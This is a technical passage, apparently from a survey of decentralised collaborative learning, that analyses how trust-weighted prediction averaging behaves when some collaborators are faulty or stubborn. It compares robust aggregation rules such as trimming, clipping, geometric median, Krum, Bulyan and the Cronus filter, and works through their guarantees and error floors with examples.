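| Third | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
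| Fourth | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The other three collaborators trust the fourth least, yet its influence is 25%, the same as theirs, because every column of trust weights sums to one. When the weights are fixed, that always produces equal influence. After the Metropolis chain lowers the others' trust in the fourth to 1/18, the fourth column sums to 2/3 and the fourth collaborator's influence falls to 10%.

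A balance explains both numbers. Suppose each of the others gives *b* the weight a, and *b* gives away g of its own trust in total. At consensus, the influence that flows to *b* must equal the influence that flows out, so (1 − π_b)a = π_b g, which gives

π_b = a/(a + g).

| Trust in *b* from each other collaborator (a) | Trust that *b* gives away (g) | Sum of *b*'s column | Influence of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
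| 1/6 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 1/18 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 10% |
| 1/18 | 1/10 | 1.07 | 36% |

The last row is not from the paper. It shows that *b* can raise its influence above everyone else's by trusting itself more, even when the others hardly trust it. The second condition rules this out, but depends partly on a row of the trust matrix that *b* sets itself. An honest collaborator calculates that row by the formula, but a stubborn one gives no trust to the others.

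The proof shows that both conditions survive when one multiplies trust matrices. Let A and B be the matrices of two rounds, A the later one, and let aₖ be the sum of column *k* in A. In the product AB, the column sum of another collaborator *r* exceeds that of *b* by

Σₖ aₖ(Bₖᵣ − Bₖ_b).

For every *k* other than *b*, the bracket is zero or positive, because *k* gives *b* its lowest trust. Only *b*'s own row can contribute negatively, since *b* may trust itself more than it trusts *r*. But that row's multiplier, a_b, is the smallest, because column *b* has the lowest sum in A. Replacing every aₖ by a_b can therefore only reduce the total, leaving a_b times the gap between columns *r* and *b* in B, which is positive by the second condition.

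Applying the same argument to a single row of A, instead of the column sums, shows that the others' trust in *b* also stays lowest in the product. Repeating the step extends this to any number of rounds. At consensus all rows of the product are identical, so each column sum is N times the corresponding influence, and the learner with the lowest column sum has the lowest influence. Weights in rounds after consensus make no difference, because averaging identical predictions leaves them unchanged. *G Method and Finite-Time Consensus* (2025) likewise notes that in DeGroot's model, any other trust matrices could replace the later ones once a group has reached consensus.

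### Several low-quality collaborators

Proposition 8 extends the result to several low-quality collaborators. The group must meet three conditions in every round up to consensus:

1. Every sound collaborator has a larger column sum than every low-quality one.
2. Take any sound collaborator *r* and any low-quality collaborator *b*. The total trust that sound collaborators give *r* must exceed the total they give *b* by more than *b*'s trust in itself exceeds its trust in *r*.
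3. Nobody trusts a low-quality collaborator, other than itself, more than it trusts any sound one.

The proposition also assumes that all weights are equal after consensus. It concludes that every low-quality collaborator has less influence than every sound one.

The third condition also applies to the low-quality collaborators, so they must trust sound members at least as much as they trust one another. Trust based on agreement can easily break this condition, because two collaborators with labels flipped in the same way make similar predictions and give each other high weights.

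The result can hold even when the condition fails. Suppose eight sound collaborators agree perfectly, two bad ones agree perfectly with each other, and the similarity between the two groups is 0.2. With fixed trust and equal confidence everywhere, each bad collaborator has 4.8% of the influence, less than half of the 10% it would have under equal shares.

The result fails when bad collaborators agree with one another much more than the sound ones do. Suppose four sound collaborators have very different data, so their similarity to one another is only 0.5, while three bad ones send identical predictions. The similarity between a sound collaborator and a bad one is again 0.2. Each sound collaborator gives every other sound one a weight of 0.16 and each bad one only 0.06. Yet each bad collaborator ends up with 16% of the influence, compared with 13% for each sound one. Together the three bad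 ones have 48%, up from 43% under plain averaging. A colluding minority can therefore gain from trust weighting more easily when the sound collaborators' data differ.

### What lowest influence guarantees

Proposition 4 guarantees that a bad collaborator has the lowest influence in the group, but it doesn't specify how low. The lowest of N influences that sum to one can be at most 1/N. In a group of ten, the proposition therefore guarantees only that a bad collaborator has no more than 10% of the influence, which is what plain averaging would give it without any trust weights. Proposition 8 likewise guarantees only that the low-quality members' combined influence is less than their share of the membership.

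A bad collaborator's actual influence may be much lower than 1/N. If nine sound collaborators agree perfectly and each has a similarity of 0.2 with a bad tenth one, fixed trust with equal confidence gives the tenth an influence of 3.3%. But this figure depends on the assumed similarities, and no proposition in the paper gives a limit below 1/N.

An influence limits how far a bad collaborator can move the consensus. The consensus is a mixture of *b*'s initial prediction, with weight π_b, and the weighted average of everyone else's, with weight 1 − π_b. Its distance from the others' average is therefore π_b times the distance between that average and *b*'s prediction. Two soft labels are at most √2 apart, so

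shift of the consensus ≤ √2·π_b.

The reasoning used to find how much bad weight is needed to change a winning class also applies to influence. Here the margin is the top class's lead in the others' weighted average.

| Influence of the bad collaborator | Largest possible shift | Margins it can overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.35 | below 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.14 | below 0.11 |
| 3.3% | 0.05 | below 0.03 |

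The bound covers only the direct effect of *b*'s initial prediction. When collaborators recompute their trust, a bad prediction also changes how much the others trust one another. If *b* sends new false predictions in later rounds instead of training on its pseudo-labels, its initial influence no longer measures its effect.

The more serious limitation is that every condition concerns the trust weights. The proof of Proposition 4 never uses the fact that *b* has bad data. If the best collaborator received the lowest trust and had the lowest column sum, the same proof would show that it had the least influence. The paper also does not prove that bad data lead to low trust. Its argument for the confidence factor assumes that trusters judge a bad collaborator more accurately on examples where they are confident.

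The main evidence for the connection is a trust matrix from midway through one run, plotted by Fan and colleagues. In it, the two collaborators with flipped labels had the lowest column sums. However, the propositions apply only if their conditions hold in every round, and they include each collaborator's trust in itself. The plot does not show these self-trust entries, and its caption does not make clear whether the column sums include them.

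### Equal trust at consensus

At consensus, all predictions are the same, so every cosine similarity is 1 and the updated trust weights are equal. Fan and colleagues also claim that the total weight that collaborators give themselves never rises as they approach consensus.

The paper does not fully prove this claim. It proves that an upper limit on the differences in the group shrinks over the rounds, and concludes from this that every collaborator's trust in the others grows. But the limit can shrink even if some pairs become less alike in a given round. For example, two hospitals that agree on one photograph can move apart on it for a round, because they trust different colleagues based on other photographs.

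Collaborators can end with equal weights but still have unequal influence on the result. In the running example, updated trust ends at one third for everyone, but the bad collaborator's influence is 28%, because its initial prediction spread while its weight was still low.

The weights become unequal if a member turns bad later, because collaborators calculate them from the same predictions they are about to average. Suppose ten collaborators agree on (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for every shared example, and then one of them sends (0, 0, 1) for every example instead. Its similarity to the others drops to 0.136, and the weight each of them gives it falls from 10% to 1.5% in that same round.

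A change to only a few examples is much harder to detect, because averaging over the shared set hides it. If the member falsifies only 1% of the examples and the others are equally confident everywhere, it keeps a weight of 9.9%, enough to overturn any label with a margin below 0.11 in one round. Fixed weights would not respond even to the blatant change, because the member would keep the trust it had earned after the first five rounds.

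## When a collaborator ignores the others

The consensus theorem of Fan and colleagues assumes that every collaborator gives some trust to every other. A stubborn collaborator, which sends the same labels every round, gives the others none, so the theorem does not apply to a group that contains one. Such a group can still reach consensus, but on the stubborn collaborator's labels.

Suppose the honest collaborators agree on the soft label y for a shared example, the stubborn one always sends s, and each honest collaborator gives it the weight e. If the honest models fit their pseudo-labels exactly, their next label is

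y′ = (1 − e)y + es, and therefore y′ − s = (1 − e)(y − s).

Every round multiplies the distance to the stubborn collaborator's label by 1 − e, so after T rounds a fraction (1 − e)ᵀ of the original distance remains. The last two columns of the table assume the stubborn collaborator puts all its probability on the runner-up.

| Weight that each honest member gives it | Distance covered after 50 rounds | Rounds needed to overturn a margin of 0.2 | Rounds needed to overturn a margin of 0.6 |
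|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40% | 19 | 47 |
| 1/18 | 94% | 4 | 9 |
| 0.1 (equal weight in a group of ten) | over 99% | 2 | 5 |

The weight of 1/18 comes from the Metropolis example of Fan and colleagues, in which the fourth collaborator has 10% of the influence. If that collaborator stopped learning, it would place no trust in the others, and its influence would rise to 100% even though nobody trusted it more than before. Proposition 4 does not protect against this, because a stubborn collaborator's trust in itself is already 1, which equals the average column sum, so its column cannot have the lowest sum.

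The honest collaborators don't have to start in agreement or give equal weights for the stubborn one to win. *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics* (2020) splits the trust matrix into r, the trust that each ordinary member gives the stubborn one, and Q, the trust among the ordinary members. Their opinions x stop changing when x = Qx + rs, where s is the stubborn member's opinion. Since each member's trust weights sum to one, the equation holds when everyone's opinion is s. This is the only solution if the ordinary members all influence one another, directly or through others, and at least one of them trusts the stubborn member. Abrahamsson and colleagues prove that the stubborn member also wins when each opinion is a random yes or no.

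Updating the trust weights can speed this up. In the earlier group of ten, nine collaborators agree on (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the tenth's weight drops to 1.5% when it switches to (0, 0, 1) for every example. If it keeps sending that label and the weights stay fixed, the wrong class becomes the most probable after 32 rounds. With updated weights, this takes 13 rounds, because the tenth collaborator's weight rises as the others' predictions move closer to its own. After 50 rounds, the other nine have moved 53% of the way to its label with fixed weights and over 98% with updated ones.

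### When the pull stays partial

If the weight changes from round to round, the share of the distance that remains is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e_T).

Since 1 − e is never more than exp(−e), this product is at most exp(−(e₁ + … + e_T)). It therefore falls to zero if the weights add up to infinity. If they add up to a finite number, the weights after some round total less than 1. Together, those later rounds multiply the product by at least 1 minus that total, so some distance always remains, provided that no single weight equals 1.

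| Weight in round t | Sum over all rounds | Distance covered after 50 rounds | Distance covered eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | infinite | over 99% | 100% |
| 0.1/t | infinite | 37% | 100% |
| 0.1/t² | 0.16 | 15% | 16% |

By contrast, honest collaborators are guaranteed to agree only if the weights between any two parts of their group add up to infinity, as Touri and Nedić showed. A defence therefore has to distinguish honest collaborators from stubborn ones, so that total trust among the honest members grows without limit while total trust in the stubborn one stays finite. Reducing all trust at the same rate does not work. Dividing everyone's trust in others by t² makes both totals finite, so the honest members may never agree, while dividing it by t leaves both totals infinite. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) studies when opinions converge in a related case, where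 members become more stubborn over time.

Trust by agreement fails this test. The formula of Fan and colleagues has a positive minimum weight, which makes honest collaborators converge but also makes the trust in a stubborn collaborator add up to infinity.

### An anchor to one's own evidence

A stubborn collaborator has less power if another is stubborn too. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* gives an example with two stubborn members and a third who listens to both and ends up halfway between them. More generally, *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) shows that everyone's final opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn members' initial opinions. It also covers partially stubborn members, who listen to others but keep giving some weight to their own initial opinion.

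Honest collaborators can use this to protect themselves. In a model of opinion change named after Friedkin and Johnsen, each member gives its initial opinion a fixed weight a in every round, and divides the other 1 − a as before. If the honest collaborators all start at y₀, the label stops changing when

y = ay₀ + (1 − a)[(1 − e)y + es].

Solving for y shows that the stubborn collaborator's share of the final label is

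(1 − a)e / ((1 − a)e + a).

| Anchor weight a | Share when e = 0.01 | Share when e = 1/18 | Share when e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 33% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 9% |

Even a small anchor stops the slow drift to 100%. The table only illustrates repeated averaging with fixed weights, and is not a theorem about training neural networks. The anchor protects the group considerably less when members update their trust. In the group of ten with one stubborn member, an anchor of 0.1 would limit that member's share to 12% if its weight stayed at 1.5%. When the others update their trust, its share settles at about 40%, and the wrong class leads by 46% to 42%. Raising the anchor to 0.3 limits the share to about 5%, even with updated trust.

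The drawback of anchoring is that it also preserves honest collaborators' mistakes. If all the collaborators are honest and trust one another equally, each one's predictions keep a fraction a of their initial distance from the group's average. The initial predictions can be poor because they come from models that have not yet learned from the group.

*Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) proves that a member's initial opinion has no effect on the outcome if the member has no anchor and hears, directly or through others, from anyone fully or partially stubborn. So if only some honest hospitals used an anchor, the others' initial predictions would have no effect on the final labels.

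### Do local labels prevent a harmful consensus?

Fan and colleagues have each collaborator keep training on its own labelled examples, which already gives it something like an anchor. For this reason, they argue that honest collaborators would not settle on a harmful consensus, given a reasonable λ (the weight of the pseudo-labels in training). Near such a consensus, an honest model could reduce its error on its own labels only by moving away from the shared labels, so the consensus would not be a stationary point.

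But a model as flexible as the convergence theorem assumes can fit both its own correct labels and the wrong shared ones. The gradient is then zero, so the harmful consensus is a stationary point.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on flexibility. Suppose a model is so inflexible that it must give the same prediction for a private example with label y and a shared example with pseudo-label ψ. It minimises the combined loss by predicting

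(y + λψ)/(1 + λ).

This is an anchor with weight 1/(1 + λ), which is two thirds at the λ of 0.5 that Fan and colleagues used. A stubborn collaborator with a weight of 1/18 would have a final share of 2.7%. If a model can fit both labels, its anchor weight on the shared example is zero, and the stubborn collaborator's share is 100%.

Real networks are presumably somewhere between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the example. A hospital with many photographs of moles will find it hard to learn that a very similar shared photograph shows a wart, but a hospital with no melanomas has no labels that contradict a false one. The local-loss argument is therefore plausible for familiar examples, but it depends on a limitation of the models that the convergence theorem rules out. The experiments don't settle this, because the collaborators with flipped labels still trained on the group's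 pseudo-labels, and none of the tests included a stubborn collaborator.

### Discarding extreme values

Instead of holding on to its own predictions, a collaborator can refuse to average in the most extreme ones it receives. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, developed a rule of this kind for networks whose members exchange numbers. If at most F of the members that it hears from are bad, each honest member does the following in every round:

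1. It discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
2. It discards the F lowest of the values below its own in the same way.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

For example, a collaborator with F = 1 gives melanoma a probability of 0.70 and receives 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0. It discards 0.80 and 0, then averages the other three values, including its own, to get 0.69.

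A bad value can survive only if it lies within the range of honest values. If a bad value above an honest collaborator's own survives, that collaborator has discarded F values at least as high. At most F − 1 of those can be bad, so the surviving value is no higher than at least one honest value. The same argument works for low values. The honest members therefore stay within the range of their initial values, however long a stubborn collaborator repeats itself. Once they agree, they discard any different value it sends, so its total weight stops growing.

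*Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) defines success as the honest members reaching agreement while staying within a range determined by their initial values. Whether they reach agreement depends on the network. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group has a member that hears from r or more members outside that group. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), the rule succeeds if no member hears from more than F malicious members and the network is (2F + 1)-robust. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that the rule fails on some networks that are only 2F-robust.

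If ten collaborators all hear from one another, the smaller of any two separate groups has at most five members, so each member hears from at least five collaborators outside the group. The network is therefore 5-robust, and the guarantee covers two bad collaborators. The CIFAR groups in Fan and colleagues' experiments also had two collaborators with flipped labels.

In sparser networks, the rule can prevent agreement even when everyone is honest. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes two groups that hold different values. Every member discards the other group's values as extreme, so no member's value ever changes.

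An honest specialist has the same problem in a fully connected group. In the earlier example, two general hospitals give melanoma a probability of 0.20 and a specialist clinic gives it a probability of 1. With F = 1, the general hospitals discard the clinic's value in every round. The clinic discards one of their values and averages its own with the other, so it moves to 0.6, then 0.4, and eventually to 0.20. The group reaches agreement within the range of the honest values but loses the only correct diagnosis.

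*Giskard* (2026) guarantees a narrower range by searching privately for the median, without a central server. The search repeatedly counts how many collaborators have values at or below a trial point, and a cryptographic check prevents any collaborator from being counted more than once. With eleven collaborators, two of them bad, the result lies between the fourth and sixth smallest of the nine honest values, apart from a small bounded error. This method limits the effect of extreme values more tightly, but it still discards a lone specialist's value.

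### Why soft labels need larger groups

These guarantees cover single numbers, whereas a soft label has one number for each class. A group could apply the rule to each class separately, but the results might not sum to one or resemble any mixture of honest labels. A stronger guarantee would ensure that the final label is a weighted average of the honest labels. For example, if every honest label gave a class zero probability, the final label would too.

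This is impossible in a group of three with three classes if each collaborator is certain of a different class and any one of them may be bad. If the first is bad, both honest labels give its class zero probability, so the final label must too. The same holds if the second or third is bad. Since nobody knows which one is bad, the final label would have to give all three classes zero probability, but its probabilities must sum to one.

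The same argument applies to C classes and F bad collaborators if F members are certain of each class. The group therefore needs more than C × F members, which corresponds to a bound by Vaidya and Garg for vectors in general. With ten classes, a group needs at least 11 collaborators to protect against one bad member and 21 to protect against two. With a hundred classes, it needs 101 to protect against one. A group of ten hospitals cannot have this guarantee on a ten-class task like CIFAR-10, though its members would rarely disagree as completely as in the worst case.

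### Clipping what peers send

A milder remedy is to keep every contribution but limit how far it can pull. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, proposed this for collaborators that exchange model parameters without a server. Collaborator *i* averages not the values xⱼ it receives but

xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τ),

where clipping shortens the difference to length τ if it is longer and otherwise leaves it alone. If a group applied this to predictions, each clipped label would lie on the line between two soft labels, so it would still sum to one.

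In the earlier group of ten, the honest label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the stubborn label (0, 0, 1) are 1.16 apart. With e = 1/18 and no clipping, the honest label moves 0.064 toward the stubborn one in the first round. Clipping at τ = 0.1 reduces this to 0.0056, and after 50 rounds the honest label has moved about 0.28 instead of 1.09. But if τ stays the same, the honest label still eventually reaches the stubborn one. To prevent this, τ has to shrink as the honest collaborators come to agree.

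He and colleagues prove what a suitable limit achieves. Let ρ be the typical distance of the honest members from their average, δ the largest weight that any honest member gives to bad ones, and γ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the honest members are connected (1 if they all hear from one another). In one round, for some constant c:

- the typical distance shrinks to at most (1 − γ + c√δ)ρ;
- the honest average moves by at most c√δ·ρ.

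The second bound shrinks with the first. If γ is greater than c√δ, adding up the movement over all rounds gives a finite total of at most

c√δ·ρ₀/(γ − c√δ),

where ρ₀ is the initial distance. This meets the condition for a partial pull, because a stubborn collaborator can move the group only while the honest members still disagree. The more they disagree at the start, the weaker the protection. The theorem also requires any two honest members to give each other the same weight, which trust weights from the formula of Fan and colleagues need not satisfy.

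The limit τ in the proof depends on distances between honest members, so a collaborator would have to know who is honest to calculate it. In their experiments, He and colleagues instead used a practical rule based on the distances to the closest neighbours. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, criticise this gap between proof and practice and give a rule that needs only an upper bound on the number of bad neighbours. Each collaborator lowers τ until it clips twice that many messages.

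In the group of ten with one stubborn member, each honest collaborator would clip two messages. The most distant is from the stubborn member, and the other is from an honest collaborator that fully agrees with the one doing the clipping. That second message is at a distance of zero, so τ is zero and the stubborn member has no influence. A specialist clinic that disagreed with nine identical general hospitals would also have no influence.

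Gaucher and colleagues prove that their rule leads to agreement in a fully connected group if fewer than a fifth of the members are bad. They also bound the total movement of the honest members' average. With one bad member among ten, this movement is at most twice the typical initial distance between an honest member and the average. The bound is useful when honest models nearly agree, but much less so on examples where they differ widely.

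Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) raised the limit in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* with a rule that comes close to the best possible tolerance, which is a third of the members in a fully connected group. They also warn that more rounds can make the result worse. One round is certain to bring the honest members closer, on average, to their starting average, but over several rounds the errors that bad members introduce can accumulate faster than the disagreement shrinks. A group that wants accurate labels may therefore do better to stop before it reaches full agreement.

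### Groups in which not everyone is connected

In the method of Fan and colleagues, every collaborator broadcasts to all the others. In larger groups, collaborators may hear from only a few neighbours, which lets a bad member in the right place do much more damage. An example from He and colleagues has two groups, A and B, joined by a single link, with one bad member connected to both. Everyone in A holds the value 0. In one case, everyone in B also holds 0, and the bad member pretends to represent another group whose members hold 1. In the other, everyone in B holds 1, and the bad member pretends to represent a group whose members hold 0.

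Group A receives the same messages in both cases, but the correct average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Any method must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them, even if the groups are so large that the bad member controls only a tiny fraction of the links. In response, He and colleagues recommend adding random links between distant parts of a network.

They also tested such a network with no bad members. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. Three robust rules, including a trimmed mean, reached only about 50% accuracy in the first group, because its members discarded what came through the single link as an outlier. Clipping did about as well as plain averaging. In other tests, on sparse networks with nine or ten honest members and two attackers, clipping was consistently the best of the rules tested under four kinds of attack. This is some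 evidence that clipping preserves unusual knowledge better than discarding does, although the members exchanged parameters, not labels.

Poorly connected groups remain hard to protect. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes that robust methods for sparse networks still need many links to keep honest members connected once the bad ones are excluded. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) combines clipping with randomly dropping suspicious links. If honest members permanently drop every link to a stubborn collaborator, its total weight is finite. On handwritten digits, a version of the method was the most accurate under all three attacks tested, and it beat a trimmed mean by up to 4.3 percentage points when the attack was hard to detect. Training still converged when attackers evaded the link-dropping step, because clipping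 limited their influence.

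## Replacing the weighted average with a robust aggregation rule

Trust weights shrink a bad collaborator's share of the average label, but they still include its label. A *robust aggregation rule* combines the labels so that the result stays near the average of the honest collaborators' labels even when some labels are bad. Researchers designed most of these rules for groups that share parameters, but a group that shares predictions can apply them to each example's soft labels separately.

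### Medians and trimmed means

The *coordinate-wise median* takes, for each class, the middle value of the probabilities the collaborators give it. In the running example, the two sound collaborators predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the bad one predicts (0, 0, 1). The medians are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so the result is not a soft label. Roux and colleagues use these three predictions to explain why they rule out coordinate-wise rules for soft labels.

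Dividing by the sum fixes this case and gives (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). It fails if three collaborators are each certain of a different class, because every middle value is then zero.

The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* drops the f highest and f lowest values for each class and averages the rest, where f is the number of bad collaborators to tolerate. With three collaborators and f = 1, only the median is left. If two more sound collaborators join and predict (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the values for the first class become 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the middle three average 0.7. The full result is about (0.70, 0.12, 0.13), which again sums to less than one.

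### The geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the labels. The plain average minimises the total squared distance, so a label pulls harder the further away it is. Under the geometric median, every label pulls equally hard at any distance. A standard way to find it, the Weiszfeld algorithm, works as follows:

1. Start from the plain average.
2. Weight each label by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
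3. Take the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops moving.

The result is always a mixture of the labels, so its entries sum to one. The table compares it with the other results for the running example. The last column gives each result's distance from (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), the average of the two sound labels.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the sound average |
|---|---|---|
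| Plain average | (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | 0.39 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.70, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.07 |
| Geometric median | (0.70, 0.18, 0.12) | 0.06 |
| First collaborator's trust weights | (0.70, 0.14, 0.16) | 0.08 |

The geometric median and the trust weights end up about equally close. The geometric median gives the three labels weights of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while the first collaborator's trust weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The bad label therefore gets a third of the weight it has under trust weighting, but the first sound label gets about four times as much weight as the second, mainly because the first lies slightly closer to the bad label. As a result, the group loses some of the benefit of averaging two independent opinions.

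### Krum and Bulyan

Krum scores each label by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the size of the group and f is the number of bad collaborators to tolerate. It returns the label with the lowest score and discards the rest. It requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so tolerating one bad collaborator takes a group of at least five.

In the enlarged running example, each score uses two neighbours.

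| Label | Krum score |
|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.040 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.035 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.080 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2.380 |

Krum returns (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which is a valid soft label, but it discards three other sound labels. Multi-Krum discards fewer by averaging several of the labels with low scores.

Krum is vulnerable when its inputs are long lists of parameters. Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious collaborator copies the honest average for every parameter except one, which it changes a great deal. Suppose there are a million parameters and honest values typically differ from their average by 0.01. Two honest updates are then about 14 apart. The attacker's update matches the average everywhere else, so it can change its one parameter by 10, a thousand times the usual deviation, and still be no further from the honest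 updates than they are from each other. If the inputs are ten class probabilities instead, the same calculation shows that the attacker can change one by only about three times the usual deviation.

Bulyan adds a second stage to stop this attack. It first runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f inputs. Then, for each number in the list, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. In a group of eleven with two bad members, it selects seven inputs and averages three values for each number. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 collaborators. Because the second stage treats each number separately, the result may not sum to one.

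### The filter in Cronus

Chang and colleagues chose a different kind of rule for Cronus, their prediction-sharing system. A group of attackers who want to move an average without standing out individually have to push in the same direction, which makes the labels vary more in that direction than in others. For each shared example, the server does the following:

1. It computes the average label and the direction in which the labels vary most (the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix).
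2. It stops and returns the average if the variance in that direction is small enough.
3. Otherwise, it discards the labels that lie furthest from the average along that direction, and starts again with the rest.

In the running example, discarding one label removes (0, 0, 1) and leaves exactly the sound average.

The filter comes from statistical work by Diakonikolas and colleagues, who proved a bound on its error. Their proof covers a version that stops once the variance is at most 9. But soft labels are never more than 1.41 apart, so their variance in any direction is at most 0.5, and without rescaling this version would never discard any. Chang and colleagues instead removed a fixed fraction of the labels in each of two passes in their experiments. Roux and colleagues say this removes half of all the labels, and they call it a simple heuristic because the theorem's statistical assumptions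 do not hold for predictions.

### Why it helps to have few numbers

The table gives each rule's breakdown point and error rate, as listed by Chang and colleagues, and the largest number of bad members the rule tolerates in a group of twenty. Each collaborator sends d numbers, σ is how much each number varies among honest collaborators, and ε is the fraction of collaborators that are bad. The error rates leave out constant factors.

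| Rule | Breakdown point | Tolerated in a group of 20 | Error grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1/n | 0 | no limit |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | 9 | σε√d |
| Krum | (n − 2)/2n | 8 | σn√d |
| Bulyan | (n − 3)/4n | 4 | σ√d |
| Cronus filter | 1/2 | 9 | σ√ε |

Zhang and colleagues list the trimmed mean and the geometric median as also tolerating any number of attackers below half.

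The factor √d is about 3 for ten classes and 520 for a network with 270,000 parameters. This difference is the main reason robust rules suit predictions better than parameters. The Cronus filter avoids the factor, but the number of participants its theorem requires grows with (d/ε) log d. For CIFAR-10, Chang and colleagues calculate that a group sharing parameters would need about a million times as many participants as one sharing predictions.

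They also present the guarantee as suitable for groups of about a dozen, which seems optimistic. With ten classes and a quarter of the group bad, (d/ε) log d is about 92, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. The theorem also allows a 10% chance of failure each time the filter runs. The filter runs once per shared example, so the theorem permits about 1,000 failures in 10,000 examples.

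The "no limit" in the first row applies to averaging parameters. The plain average of soft labels is off by at most 1.41 times the fraction of bad collaborators, so it has no breakdown point in the same sense.

### Cronus under attack

Chang and colleagues tested each rule against the largest number of malicious members it is meant to tolerate. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest collaborators.

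| Rule | What the group shared | Malicious members | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Parameters | 1 | 88.4 | 11.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Parameters | 15 | 89.1 | 15.1 |
| Krum | Parameters | 13 | 84.5 | 18.0 |
| Bulyan | Parameters | 4 | 89.0 | 75.6 |
| Cronus filter | Predictions | 15 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Cronus's largest loss across the four datasets was 2.1 points, although one passage in the paper gives the CIFAR-10 loss as 4.8%. The comparison changes both the aggregation rule and what the group shares. The table has no results for a plain average of predictions, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from the filter.

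The claim has not held up against later attacks. Roux and colleagues tested Cronus against the attack in which nine of twenty members all vote for the class least similar to the one the honest members favour. On CINIC-10, accuracy under this attack was 45.9% with plain averaging, 65.9% with the Cronus filter and 71.2% with the geometric median. On CIFAR-10, an honest group reached 87.7%, while accuracy under attack was 68.4% with plain averaging, 74.5% with the Cronus filter and 78.4% with the geometric median.

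The difference between 2.1 and 13 points on CIFAR-10 reflects both the attack and how the two systems trained their models. Chang and colleagues had tried only label flipping and attacks adapted from parameter sharing, none of which was designed to exploit predictions.

### Honest disagreement sets a floor on the error

A breakdown point is the number of bad inputs at which a guarantee ends, and says little about the size of the error below that number. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a measure of this error that applies to any rule. A rule has the robustness constant κ (kappa) if, whichever n − f inputs are the honest ones,

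(distance from the result to the honest average)² ≤ κ × honest spread.

The honest spread is the average squared distance of the honest inputs from their own average. If the honest collaborators all agree, the spread is zero and the rule must return exactly their label. A smaller κ is better, but no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f).

A group of twenty with two bad members shows where this floor comes from. Suppose eighteen collaborators give melanoma a probability of 0 and two give it a probability of 1. If the two are the bad members, the honest members all agree and the rule must return 0. But the two may instead be honest specialists, with the bad members among the eighteen. The honest inputs are then sixteen zeros and two ones, whose average is 1/9. The rule's inputs are the same in both cases, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is 1/81. The honest spread is 1/9 × 8/9 = 8/81.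 The error is therefore 1/8 of the spread, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 20 and f = 2.

The last column of the table shows the square root of the floor, which is the error as a multiple of the typical distance between an honest label and the honest average.

| Bad members in a group of 20 | Lowest possible κ | Error allowed, in typical honest distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
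| 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 2.12 |

With nine bad members, the same example has eleven zeros and nine ones. The right answer is 0 if the bad members gave the ones, but 9/11, or 0.82, if honest members did, and the rule returns 0 either way. Even without the requirement to return 0 when the honest members agree, any single answer would be wrong by at least 0.41 in one of these cases. This error is unavoidable because honest collaborators with different data produce the same pattern of labels as an honest majority under attack.

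Some rules, such as the median, do much worse than the floor. Suppose nine honest collaborators give a class a probability of 1, nine give it 0, and two bad ones also give it 0. The honest average is 0.5, but the median of all twenty values is 0. Its squared error of 0.25 equals the honest spread, so κ for the median is at least 1, eight times the floor. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end returns 0.44, much closer to the honest average.

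### When the plain average does better

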